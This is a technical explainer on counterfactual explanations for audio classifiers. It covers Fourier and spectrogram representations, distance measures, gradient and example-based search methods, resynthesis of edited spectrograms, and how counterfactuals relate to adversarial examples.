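# Counterfactual explanations for audio classifiers: finding the smallest change to a sound that changes its label

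## What a counterfactual explanation of a sound is

An audio classifier assigns a label to a recording, such as the emotion in a voice or the genre of a song. A counterfactual explanation of that label is a second version of the recording, changed as little as possible, that the classifier labels differently. The difference between the two versions serves as the reason for the original label. The idea developed around automated decisions about people, such as loan decisions, and has been applied to sound more recently and much less often.

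In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) give an example that starts with a clip of an actor singing, which a neural network trained to recognise emotions labelled "calm". They altered the strength of selected frequencies in short slices of the clip, and the same network labelled the result "sad". Pictures of the two clips look almost identical. The difference in amplitude is too small to hear, and there is a small spike of noise about 1.6 seconds in.

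Subtracting one clip from the other gives the complete change in numbers, but a person who played both would hear almost no difference and would learn nothing about what the network treats as calm.

### From a recording to a label

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements taken at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Speech and music classifiers often work at 16,000 samples per second. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, trained an emotion classifier on voice clips padded or cropped to three seconds, so each clip began as 48,000 numbers.

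A single sample means little by itself. The Fourier transform rewrites the list as a sum of pure tones. For a recording of $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ it computes, for each whole number $k$ from 0 to $N-1$,

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

Each $X_k$ is a complex number that describes one frequency. Its magnitude $|X_k|$ gives the strength of the tone, and its angle gives the phase, the point in its cycle at which the tone starts. The inverse transform recovers the samples exactly. A 30-second music clip at 16,000 samples per second has 480,000 samples and about half as many distinct frequencies, spaced a thirtieth of a hertz (cycle per second) apart. Kelly and Chockler likewise give a figure of roughly 240,000 frequencies for their music clips.

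Each of those tones runs the whole length of the clip, so the magnitudes alone don't show when a note began. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and transforms each one separately. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) applied it to one-second recordings of spoken digits, sampled 8,000 times per second. Each window was 455 samples long (about 57 milliseconds) and began 35 samples after the previous one, producing a table of 228 frequencies by 230 moments. A longer window would have separated neighbouring frequencies more finely but blurred the timing.

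A spectrogram keeps the magnitudes in the table and discards the phases. Many classifiers take a mel spectrogram, which pools the frequencies into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly in line with human pitch perception. Zhang and Lim used 128 frequency bins, and their network processed the table as a two-dimensional image. This is a common choice, and one reason methods for explaining image classifiers carry over to audio so readily.

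Because the spectrogram omits phase, a person who edits it has to supply phases to turn it back into sound, either by copying them from the original recording or by estimating them. The windows also overlap, so neighbouring columns of the spectrogram constrain one another, and an edited spectrogram may not correspond to any possible sound. The resulting clip then has a slightly different spectrogram from the edited one, and the classifier may not give it the intended label.

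The classifier's last step produces one score for each label it knows. Usually a function called softmax turns raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} e^{z_l}}$$

The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a large change in the scores can leave the label the same, and a small one can change it. If the score for "calm" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label is still "calm". But if "calm" scores 0.41 and "sad" scores 0.40, moving 0.01 from "calm" to "sad" changes the label to "sad".

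### The definition and the objective

The standard definition comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on law and automated decisions. In its example, a loan applicant learns that they were refused because their income was £30,000, and that they would have received the loan if it had been £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual explanation states that a model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. The paper calls this the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs, a phrase borrowed from philosophy.

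A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's output depends on its input, without describing the model's internal workings. This was its original appeal, since a modern network may contain millions of interacting numbers that no layperson could follow.

To find such an input, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed one, $f_w$ is the trained model with its weights $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the target output. The first term measures how far the model's output on $x'$ is from that target. The second, $d(x, x')$, measures how far $x'$ is from the original. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two terms. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights.

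In practice Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ with one value of $\lambda$, raise $\lambda$, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. A toy case shows why the raising matters. Let the input be a single dial set at 0, let the model's score equal the dial setting, let the target be 1, and let the distance be $|x'|$. For any fixed $\lambda$ above one half, the minimum lies at

$$x' = 1 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

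With $\lambda = 1$ the search stops halfway, at 0.5, and with $\lambda = 10$ it reaches 0.95. The distance term always keeps the solution short of the target.

The toy case also shows that this objective can produce a larger edit than is needed to change the label, because it is set by a target score. If the label changes as soon as the score passes 0.5, a value of $\lambda$ just above 1 is enough, and continuing to a score of 0.95 nearly doubles the size of the edit. Someone who wants the smallest edit that changes the label should stop when the score first passes 0.5, or choose a modest target.

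For audio, $x$ might be the 48,000 samples of a voice clip, its spectrogram, or its Fourier transform. The same formula applies to all three, but the explanation depends on the choice because $d$ measures distance in the chosen representation, and two clips that are close as lists of samples may be far apart as spectrograms.

### Validity, minimality and plausibility

Researchers have proposed many properties that a good counterfactual should have. Three of them carry most of the weight for sound.

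Validity means that the classifier gives the changed input the new label. This is easy to check by running the classifier again, and a search that fails the check has not produced an explanation. Validity does not guarantee that the same change will work on other inputs. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the usual distance-based methods all belong to a family whose changes need only work for the one input in question. They illustrate this with an invented classifier that picks an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. Switching the activity from reading to skiing changes the recommendation on a freezing day, but on a mild day the classifier recommends the same cinema trip for a skier as it did for the reader. Likewise, an edit that changes one clip's label from "calm" to "sad" may not do the same for another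 clip.

Minimality means that no smaller change would also have altered the label. "Smaller" can refer to two measures, and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) separates them into proximity, the total distance between the two inputs, and sparsity, the number of features that differ. These measures can conflict. Turning a whole recording down slightly changes every sample by a small amount, while silencing a single drum hit changes few samples but by a large amount.

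Plausibility, for a sound, is the degree to which a listener would accept the changed version as a natural recording. Work on other kinds of data tends to calculate plausibility rather than ask people to judge it. The benchmark library *CEL* (2026), for example, fits a statistical model to the data and scores each counterfactual by its probability under that model. Such calculations may not match human judgment. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard computed measures. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures did not reliably help. The study used tables, not sounds, and was too small to detect modest effects. Still, computed measures seem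 unlikely to do better on recordings, where plausibility depends so much on hearing.

Each of the three requirements is easy to meet if the others don't matter. A different recording of the same singer performing the same words sadly is plausible, and it is valid if the classifier labels it correctly, but it differs from the calm version in thousands of ways. The classifier might label a burst of static "sad", but the static wouldn't convince a listener. In the pair from Kelly and Chockler, the label changed, the edit was tiny, and the result sounds like the original. The pair does well on all three requirements, but a listener still can't tell from it why the label changed. Such edits closely resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed, usually imperceptibly, to make a model err.

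### Which parts mattered, and what would change the label

According to Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, explanations of audio models still rely mainly on attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The result is usually a heatmap laid over a spectrogram, showing which parts mattered. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the sound that would have given it another label.

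Becker and colleagues studied both questions in one network, which labelled the speaker in a spectrogram as male or female with about 96% accuracy. They used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Most of the relevance fell at low frequencies. From this the researchers guessed that the network relied on the fundamental frequency of the voice (its pitch) and the first few overtones. The heatmap could not confirm this, since low frequencies contain other things too.

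They then stretched or squeezed the frequency axis of each test spectrogram, by a factor of 1.5 or 0.66, so that men's voices took on roughly the pitch and overtone spacing of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20%. Since the task had only two labels, the network gave the opposite label about four times in five. This result is much stronger evidence than the first, because it shows the label changing in response to a specific change in the input. It is still not a full counterfactual explanation, because the researchers fixed the factors in advance instead of searching for the smallest shift that changed the label, and they edited spectrograms rather than playable recordings. Rescaling the axis also moves the resonances of the vocal tract, so the change in pitch may not account for the whole effect.

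The two questions can have flatly different answers, as Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show with a few lines of arithmetic. Take three features $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, each either present (1) or absent (0), and a model with the score

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The system decides "yes" when the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22. A popular attribution method, which averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added, gives them weights of 6, 6 and 10. Removing only the third feature leaves a score of 2, and removing only $A_1$ or only $A_2$ leaves 11, so the decision is still "yes" in each case. The decision changes only when both $A_1$ and $A_2$ are removed. These two features therefore form the only counterfactual explanation, which does not include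 the third feature even though the attribution method ranks it as the most important.

Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score correctly gives $A_3$ a weight of zero and $A_1$ and $A_2$ one half each. But a different rule, under which removing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ would be enough to change the decision, produces the same weights, so a reader can't tell from them which rule applies.

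### Why sound is harder than a loan application

The variables in a loan application have names, so an applicant can understand and perhaps act on a counterfactual such as "If your income had been £45,000". The equivalent for a recording would list thousands of changes to individual samples, such as changing sample number 25,600 from 0.01 to 0.03. Moving to the frequency domain is of limited help, because a single frequency out of 240,000 isn't a note or an instrument, and a real note spreads its energy over a fundamental and many overtones.

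One response is to supply the names separately. Das and Hitzler compute 57 acoustic measurements for each three-second segment and attach words to eight of them. For example, they tag a segment "bright" if the centre of mass of its spectrum falls in the top quarter of the training data, and "dark" if it falls in the bottom quarter. They call the tags proxies, not exact measurements of what people hear. Zhang and Lim similarly use six cues for voices, including loudness, average pitch, speaking rate and "shrillness", their word for the proportion of energy above 500 hertz. Such lists make explanations readable but limit them to what is on the list. If a classifier responded to a hum in the recording equipment, none of the six vocal cues would reveal it.

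Pictures are a poor alternative to sound because few people can read a spectrogram. Zhang and Lim replaced theirs with a coloured bar, aligned with the spoken words, to mark the moments that mattered most, but one of the 14 people in their first study thought the colours showed the rise and fall of the voice. Listening avoids that kind of misreading, but it requires a playable clip that still has the new label after it is saved. Kelly and Chockler found that their smallest edits often disappeared when they saved the result as an ordinary WAV file, because the format rounds each sample to a whole number.

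Researchers also disagree about whether a listener needs to understand the result. Kelly and Chockler's companion paper, *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026), uses "explanation" for a formal relation between causes and an outcome, and includes no user study because human intuition forms no part of that relation. Zhang and Lim hold that an explanation has to connect with concepts and examples that people already know. Both positions are defensible, since a list of frequencies may be enough for an engineer looking for a fault, but not for someone who wants to know why a program labelled their voice as sad. Wachter and colleagues thought that researchers would need a better account of what separates real examples from impossible ones before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about natural images, and recordings pose the same problem.

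## What counts as a small change, and how the smallest one is searched for

Any search for the smallest change needs a rule for measuring size, and two sensible rules can produce two different explanations of the same label. An invented classifier with only two inputs is enough to show this. The inputs are the level $L$ of a low frequency band and the level $H$ of a high one, both in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB multiplies the energy by ten. The classifier computes

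$$s = 0.2H - 0.1L - 5$$

and outputs "siren" when $s$ is above zero. A recording with $L = 60$ and $H = 50$ scores $-1$, so it gets some other label. More treble would raise the score and so would less bass. Any mixture of the two reaches zero, the edge of the "siren" region, as long as the changes $\Delta L$ and $\Delta H$ satisfy

$$0.2\,\Delta H - 0.1\,\Delta L = 1$$

Infinitely many pairs $(\Delta L, \Delta H)$ change the label. The pair with the smallest Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\Delta L^2 + \Delta H^2}$, lies in the direction in which the score rises fastest, with $L$ falling by 2 dB and $H$ rising by 4 dB. The pair with the smallest sum of absolute changes, $|\Delta L| + |\Delta H|$, raises $H$ by 5 dB and leaves $L$ the same, because a decibel of treble moves the score by 0.2 and a decibel of bass moves it by only 0.1.

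Now let a change in $H$ count four times as much per decibel, so that the search minimises $\Delta L^2 + 16\,\Delta H^2$. At the minimum, each band's change is proportional to its effect on the score divided by its weight, which is $-0.1$ for $L$ and $0.2/16 = 0.0125$ for $H$. The ratio is eight to one in size, so the smallest change that brings the score to zero lowers $L$ by 8 dB and raises $H$ by 1 dB. The explanation has changed from "more treble" to "less bass", although the classifier is the same.

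| Measure of size | Change in $L$ (dB) | Change in $H$ (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | −2 | +4 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | +5 |
| Largest single change | −3.3 | +3.3 |
| Euclidean, $H$ costs four times as much | −8 | +1 |
| Sum of absolute changes, $H$ costs four times as much | −10 | 0 |

Every row is a correct answer. A counterfactual explanation therefore means little unless it comes with the measure that produced it.

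Wachter and colleagues ran into the same effect with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, and the researchers asked what would lower the prediction to average. With unscaled squared Euclidean distance, the answer was an impossible grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Exam scores span a much wider range than grade-point averages, so one point on the exam is a much smaller change than one point of grade-point average. After the researchers scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the answer became a grade-point average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

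The measure they ended up recommending as a first choice is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its own median across the data. Features that vary a lot are cheap to change. Sums of absolute values also tend to leave most features alone, and here the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 while the exam score fell to 32.4, which fits in one short sentence. Carried over to the two bands, the formula gives the last row of the table if $L$ typically strays 8 dB from its median and $H$ only 2 dB. The explanation then depends on the collection of recordings as well as on the classifier.

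### Distances between sounds

Two band levels are already a summary of a sound. On the raw samples, Euclidean distance goes wrong in a way that any listener would notice. A 1 kHz tone completes one cycle every millisecond, so a delay of half a millisecond (eight samples, at 16,000 samples per second) puts each peak where a trough used to be. A steady tone sounds exactly the same after the delay. But subtracting the delayed copy from the original leaves a tone of twice the amplitude, which has four times the energy of the tone itself. For a tone of frequency $f$ and a delay $\tau$, the energy of the difference, as a multiple of the tone's own energy, is

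$$4\sin^2(\pi f \tau)$$

The difference between silence and the tone is the tone itself, so it is exactly as large as the tone. By this measure, silence is closer to the tone than a copy that no listener could tell from the original.

A spectrogram discards phase, so the two tones have practically the same spectrogram and the distance between them is close to zero, as it should be. But discarding phase can also hide differences that people hear. A single click contains every frequency at equal strength. Scrambling the phases of those frequencies turns the click into a hiss as long as the analyzed sound, without changing the magnitudes. If a single Fourier transform covers a 30-second clip, a click and 30 seconds of hiss can be at distance zero. A spectrogram uses short windows, so it can hide this kind of difference only within a few hundredths of a second.

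Work on time series (measurements repeated at regular intervals, such as a heart trace) often uses dynamic time warping instead, which compares two series after locally stretching and squeezing them so that their shapes line up. The half-millisecond delay then counts as little or no change. If the stretching has no limit, so does a delay of a fifth of a second to a drum hit with silence on either side.

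Counting the altered features instead of adding up the alterations doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on how the sound is represented. Kelly and Chockler report that changing one frequency out of 240,000 changed the label 58% of the time. This is the sparsest possible change when counted in frequencies, but each frequency runs through the whole clip, so the same edit alters practically every sample. Other measures account for hearing directly, for instance by discounting any change below the masking threshold, the level below which a change can't be heard over the rest of the recording.

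The best way to measure a change to a sound depends on what the edit is for. If a person will listen to the result, a distance computed on the audio samples is the hardest measure to defend.

### Following the gradient

A person can solve for the smallest change by hand when there are two inputs, but a three-second voice clip has 48,000 samples, each of them an input. The usual way to search them is to follow the gradient, which lists how fast the objective would rise if each input rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all 48,000 of these slopes in a single backward pass. Estimating them by nudging one sample at a time would take 48,000 runs of the classifier.

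On a waveform, with the objective from Wachter and colleagues, the search goes like this:

1. Make a copy $x'$ of the recording $x$.
2. Run the classifier on $x'$ and compute the objective, with its target term weighted by $\lambda$ and its distance term.
3. Compute the slope of the objective for every sample of $x'$.
4. Move every sample a little way downhill. Cut off values outside the range that an audio file can hold.
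5. Run the classifier again and stop if it outputs the new label. If progress has stalled, raise $\lambda$. Then go back to step 3.

In the two-band example, the score has constant slopes of $-0.1$ in $L$ and $0.2$ in $H$. Following them happens to be the shortest Euclidean route, so a sketch can leave out the distance term. Suppose each step lowers $L$ by 0.8 dB and raises $H$ by 1.6 dB. The score goes from $-1$ to $-0.6$, then $-0.2$, then $0.2$, and the search stops with $L$ down 2.4 dB and $H$ up 4.8 dB, a fifth more than necessary. Repeatedly halving the gap between the last two points closes in on the true answer of 2 dB and 4 dB. Shorter steps would also get closer to it, but would need more classifier runs.

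Because a neural network is nonlinear, its slopes change after every step, and the search can settle into a local minimum, a change that no slight adjustment improves even though a quite different change would be smaller. To guard against this, Wachter and colleagues ran Adam (a standard optimiser that adapts its step size for each input) from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggest offering the other end points as alternative explanations. Restarts help, but they can't prove that a change is the smallest possible. Finding a valid change of size 5 proves only that the smallest one is no bigger than 5, so "smallest" in this literature nearly always means the smallest found.

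The stopping rule deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a search method can score well on distance by stopping before the label changes. *M-CELS* (2024) compares several methods on seven sets of multichannel time series, none of them sound recordings. One method, Alibi, is an optimiser in the style of Wachter and colleagues. It made the smallest changes, but the average probability of the target label stayed below 50%, and the paper counts its counterfactuals as invalid. This is a little harsh, since one of the datasets has 25 labels, and with that many a probability well under 50% can still be the highest.

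A search can also go past the smallest change that flips the label, to leave a safety margin. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, measured how much larger this makes the change, again on time series that were not audio. Their search could stop when the target label reached a probability of 51%, or continue until it reached 95%. Continuing to 95% raised the total absolute change by about 31% for one network and 15% for another. That increase seems small when the new label has to hold after the sound is saved to an audio file and loaded again.

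The same loop runs on a spectrogram, with the cells of the table as inputs instead of the samples. Each slope is now for the energy at a particular frequency and time, such as near 2,000 hertz at 0.4 seconds, which comes much closer to explaining the label than a slope for sample number 6,400. Magnitudes can't be negative, so step 4 sets any negative values to zero. The loop produces a table of numbers, which can't be played directly as sound.

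### Getting back to sound

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, took a method for finding minimal changes to images and applied it to music classifiers whose input was spectral magnitudes. They warn that producing valid audio from such changes requires special care.

The missing phase is the most obvious difficulty. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, reuse the phase of the original recording:

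$$x_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ISTFT}\bigl((M \odot X)\, e^{jX_{\text{phase}}}\bigr)$$

Here $X$ is the magnitude spectrogram, $M$ is a mask that keeps some cells and removes others, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and ISTFT is the inverse short-time Fourier transform. This masking method picks out the parts of a sound that support the current label. It does not search for a counterfactual, but the same formula works for an edited spectrogram. The formula works best when the edit only strengthens or weakens energy that was already there. If the edit adds a new note to a quiet region, the note is likely to sound rough because the phases there come from faint background noise.

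The alternative is to estimate the phases. The Griffin–Lim algorithm starts with guessed phases, converts the spectrogram to sound, computes the spectrogram of that sound, keeps its phases, restores the intended magnitudes, and repeats. The result usually gets close to the intended magnitudes, but it can't match them exactly if no sound has them, as is normal for an edited spectrogram.

Each spoken-digit spectrogram from Becker and colleagues held 52,440 magnitudes (228 frequencies by 230 moments), all computed from the same 8,000 audio samples. Choosing every magnitude independently would mean setting more than six times as many numbers as the sound has, so almost no spectrogram made that way would match a real waveform.

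Suppose a search silences one column of that table. The windows were 455 samples long and started 35 samples apart, so thirteen of them cover any given moment, and the inverse transform combines all thirteen. If they are weighted equally, silencing one lowers the amplitude by a thirteenth, about 0.7 dB. The spectrogram classified during the search had a gap, but the playable version has a dip that hardly anyone would notice, and its recomputed spectrogram has no gap. If the gap changed the label, the playable version will probably get the original label.

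The mel scale also loses detail about frequency. A window of 1,024 samples gives 513 frequencies, and pooling them into 128 mel bands leaves an average of about four per band. A search that edits the mel spectrogram may result in adding 3 dB to band 100, which either a whistle at one frequency or a hiss across the whole band could produce. The classifier would not distinguish the two sounds, but a listener certainly would. Paissan and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their mask to the ordinary spectrogram and computing the mel features from the result every time they run the classifier.

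A counterfactual search can also change the waveform samples directly while still measuring distance on the spectrogram. Backpropagation can pass through the Fourier transform, the magnitudes and the pooling, so the search can treat these steps as the first layers of the network. The result is already a waveform, so there is no need to estimate phase or repair a spectrogram that no waveform could produce. However, the edits are no longer neat patches in a spectrogram, and someone has to work out afterwards what changed.

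A 16-bit audio file stores each sample in steps of 1/32,768 of full scale, so rounding can remove an edit smaller than half a step when the file is saved. The search should therefore continue until the classifier gives the new label to the saved file after it is loaded back in.

A test by Paissan and colleagues gives another reason to check labels rather than assume them. They tried their masks on recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound with added noise. When the classifier received only the part that the mask had selected as supporting its label, it gave that label again in just 42% of cases, the best rate of any method in the comparison.

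### Borrowing from a real example

Gradient search needs access to the inside of a network, and some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no gradients. It also starts from the clip alone, so nothing in the basic objective ties the result to real recordings. Native Guide, the method in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020), avoids both problems by copying pieces from a real example.

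One search method begins with the nearest unlike neighbour, or "native guide", which is the closest item in the training data that the classifier labels differently from the original. This neighbour is already a valid and natural counterfactual, but it usually differs from the original almost everywhere.

The algorithm next finds the stretch of the neighbour that matters most to its label. For suitable networks, Delaney and colleagues use a class activation map, which calculates the importance of each moment from the network's last layers. For other models, they suggest an attribution method that needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The algorithm takes a short stretch with the highest importance, pastes it over the same moments of the original, and runs the classifier. If the label hasn't changed, it lengthens the stretch and tries again.

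The procedure always changes the label, because in the worst case the stretch grows until it has replaced the whole original with the neighbour, which already had the other label. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) reports that Native Guide changed the label every time on 15 sets of single-channel series. The procedure may not find the smallest change, though, because it considers only one unbroken stretch, from one neighbour, in the place the importance map points to.

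Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with the objective from Wachter and colleagues, stopping the latter search once the target label reached a probability of one half. They minimised the objective with the Nelder–Mead method, which compares scores at a cluster of points and uses no gradients, so the comparison is more a test of the objective than of gradient search. Both methods' results were closer to the original than the unlike neighbour was, by the sum of absolute changes and by Euclidean distance. By the largest single change, however, the Nelder–Mead results were further away than the neighbour, because the search added isolated, erratic spikes to otherwise untouched heart traces, as the plots show. A search that minimises a sum can still make one very large change, as the second row of the siren table suggested.

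Four automatic detectors of unusual data then checked the results for five datasets. In 18 of the 20 comparisons, they flagged fewer of Native Guide's counterfactuals than of the optimiser's. One comparison was a tie, and in the other they flagged more of Native Guide's. On heart traces, one detector flagged 50% of the optimiser's results and 16% of Native Guide's. The direction of the difference is convincing, but its size is less so, because another detector flagged only 22% of the same optimiser's results. A counterfactual that contains a piece of real data can also still look unusual as a whole. On a set of simulated shapes, the strictest detector flagged half of Native Guide's counterfactuals. The evaluation didn't include any human judgements of the results.

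Delaney and colleagues built Native Guide for time series in general, and none of their five datasets contains sound recordings. Their longest series had 286 values, which would last less than a fiftieth of a second at 16,000 samples per second. Schlegel and Seidl list a set of spoken Arabic digits among the field's common benchmarks in *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), but that set has several channels, and they class Native Guide as a single-channel method.

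The closest thing to an audio test is in *Multi-SpaCE*, which includes the FordA dataset. Hugging Face's *Timeseries classification with a Transformer model* describes this as engine noise captured by a motor sensor and used to detect a fault. Each series has 500 values. Native Guide changed the label in all 100 cases it was tried on, with an average Euclidean change of 13.66. The paper's own method also copies from the neighbour, but uses an evolutionary search to choose which points to copy, and its average change was 7.29. A third method, Glacier, averaged only 0.59 when it worked, but it worked in just 20% of cases. Nobody played the results as sound, and Native Guide does not appear to have been tried on ordinary speech, music or environmental recordings.

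Applied to waveforms as it stands, it would probably do badly, and the first step is where it would go wrong. The squared Euclidean distance between two clips $x$ and $y$ is

$$\|x - y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\langle x, y\rangle$$

The last term multiplies the clips sample by sample and adds up the products. For unrelated recordings, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving the energy of $x$ plus the energy of $y$. The "nearest" clip with another label is then the quietest one. Adjusting every clip to the same loudness doesn't help, because it makes them all about equally far away. Choosing the guide by the distance between spectrograms would be more sensible.

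Pasting would also produce audible clicks, because the waveform jumps wherever two clips meet. *Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) describes a method for signals cut into windows that swaps in a similar window from another class and smooths the join, much like a crossfade in sound editing. Smoothing won't help if the guide has a different word, or a rest, at the moment being replaced.

Pasting a segment also replaces every frequency in that stretch of time, so it can't separate "brighter" from "louder". Methods built for multichannel series look more promising, because a spectrogram can be treated as a time series with one channel per frequency band. CoMTE, the first of these, copies whole channels from the neighbour. CONFETTI, by Paredes Cetina and colleagues, pastes a stretch as Native Guide does, then uses an evolutionary search to choose, for each time step and channel in that stretch,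 whether to keep the original value or the neighbour's. On their seven datasets, it left about 85% of the values unchanged, against about 56% for CoMTE. The longest of those series had 207 steps and the widest had 24 channels. Spectrograms are far larger, and an edit that mixes cells from two recordings would have all the resynthesis problems described above.

The deeper limit is that the training set may contain no close neighbour. Zhang and Lim point out that speech is so varied that a real training example is likely to be quite different from the clip being explained. Two actors reading the same sentence differ in voice, pace and microphone even when they express the same emotion. Zhang and Lim therefore used a generative model to produce the counterfactual voice instead of searching for one.

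## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Finding an adversarial example that fools a classifier involves much the same search as finding a counterfactual that explains its label. DeepFool, a well-known method for fooling image classifiers, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap when they proposed counterfactual explanations, and called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

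Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, make the case formally. Both fields solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_w(x') = y' \neq y$$

where $y$ is the original label and $y'$ the new one. The two fields have often measured the distance $d$ differently. As the siren classifier showed, that can change the answer, but it doesn't make this a different kind of problem. Browne and Swift therefore see a puzzle. The same calculation gives a loan applicant a sensible reason in one field and produces baffling mistakes in the other.

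### Comparing the methods

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared working methods from the two fields. They began with classifiers whose score is linear, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. For these, the objective from Wachter and colleagues has an exact solution under squared Euclidean distance. Let $m$ be the gap between the target score and the current one, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on distance (in the original objective it weighted the other term). The best change is then

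$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\, w$$

DeepFool heads for a score of zero, and its step is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With a target of zero, $m$ equals $-f(x)$, so the two formulas differ only by $\lambda$ and agree in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The paper gives a non-zero $\lambda$ for an exact match, but with that value the first formula misses its target score. For the siren classifier, $w$ is $(-0.1, 0.2)$, $\|w\|^2$ is 0.05 and the score is $-1$. DeepFool lowers the bass by 2 dB and raises the treble by 4 dB, which is the smallest Euclidean change found earlier, so an attacker and an explainer would produce the same sound.

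Because neural networks are not linear, the paper approximates them as linear near each input and bounds how far apart the two results can be. The bounds are tighter when the input is already close to changing its label.

The experiments used records of people's incomes, bail decisions and credit applications. For each person, the researchers computed a counterfactual change and an adversarial change, then compared how the two ranked the features. Between methods of the same type, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. It was lower when one method followed gradients and the other searched through a generative model. One such pair had an average correlation of 0.63 for a neural network on the income data.

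The experimental setup makes these numbers less surprising. The experiments used Euclidean distance throughout and let every feature change. Counterfactual explanations usually differ from adversarial examples by using a distance that favours few changes and by not allowing changes to features such as age. The correlations show that methods from both fields give similar results when researchers apply them to the same problem. None of the data was audio, and a table of personal details has far fewer inputs than a recording.

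### Four ways to tell them apart

Some cases are awkward for any proposed distinction. For example, a network labelled the singer's original clip "calm" but labels three altered versions "sad". In the first, nobody can hear the change. In the second, a burst of static is added over the same calm voice. In the third, the voice sounds natural and a listener would also call it sad.

| What would make a clip adversarial | Inaudible change | Static | Sad-sounding voice |
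|---|---|---|---|
| People can't perceive the change | adversarial | not adversarial | not adversarial |
| It is improbable as a real recording | unclear | adversarial | not adversarial |
| Its maker meant to deceive | depends on the maker | depends on the maker | depends on the maker |
| The new label is wrong | adversarial | adversarial | not adversarial |

Perceptibility is the wrong test for the static, which a listener can hear clearly without knowing why it should be sad. Browne and Swift make the same objection with images in which changing one plainly visible pixel changes the label. The single-frequency edits that Kelly and Chockler found raise a similar doubt about sound. The line between audible and inaudible is also blurred in practice. In a listening test for *SirenAttack* (2019), online participants heard the original spoken command word in 92% of the altered clips and never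 heard the word that the network reported. Yet 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy.

*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024), a paper on images, defines the second test precisely. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples must both be close to the original and receive the target label. A counterfactual must also have a probability of at least $\epsilon$ under the distribution of real data, while an adversarial example must have a probability of at most $\epsilon$. This definition works well for the static and the sad-sounding voice.

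The inaudible change is harder to judge. The clip sounds as natural as the original, and real recordings contain plenty of faint noise, but the particular pattern that changes the label may almost never arise by chance. Nobody knows the true distribution of recordings, so the judgment depends on the generative model used to approximate it and on the choice of $\epsilon$. Browne and Swift add that improbable inputs still occur when someone introduces them deliberately. Altered images can still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them.

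Nobody can tell from a sound alone what the person who changed it intended. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a loan applicant who gets approval by falsely reporting two extra pets. The bank's engineer could use the same change to learn that the model uses the number of pets. He argues that a definition should not depend on anyone's intention.

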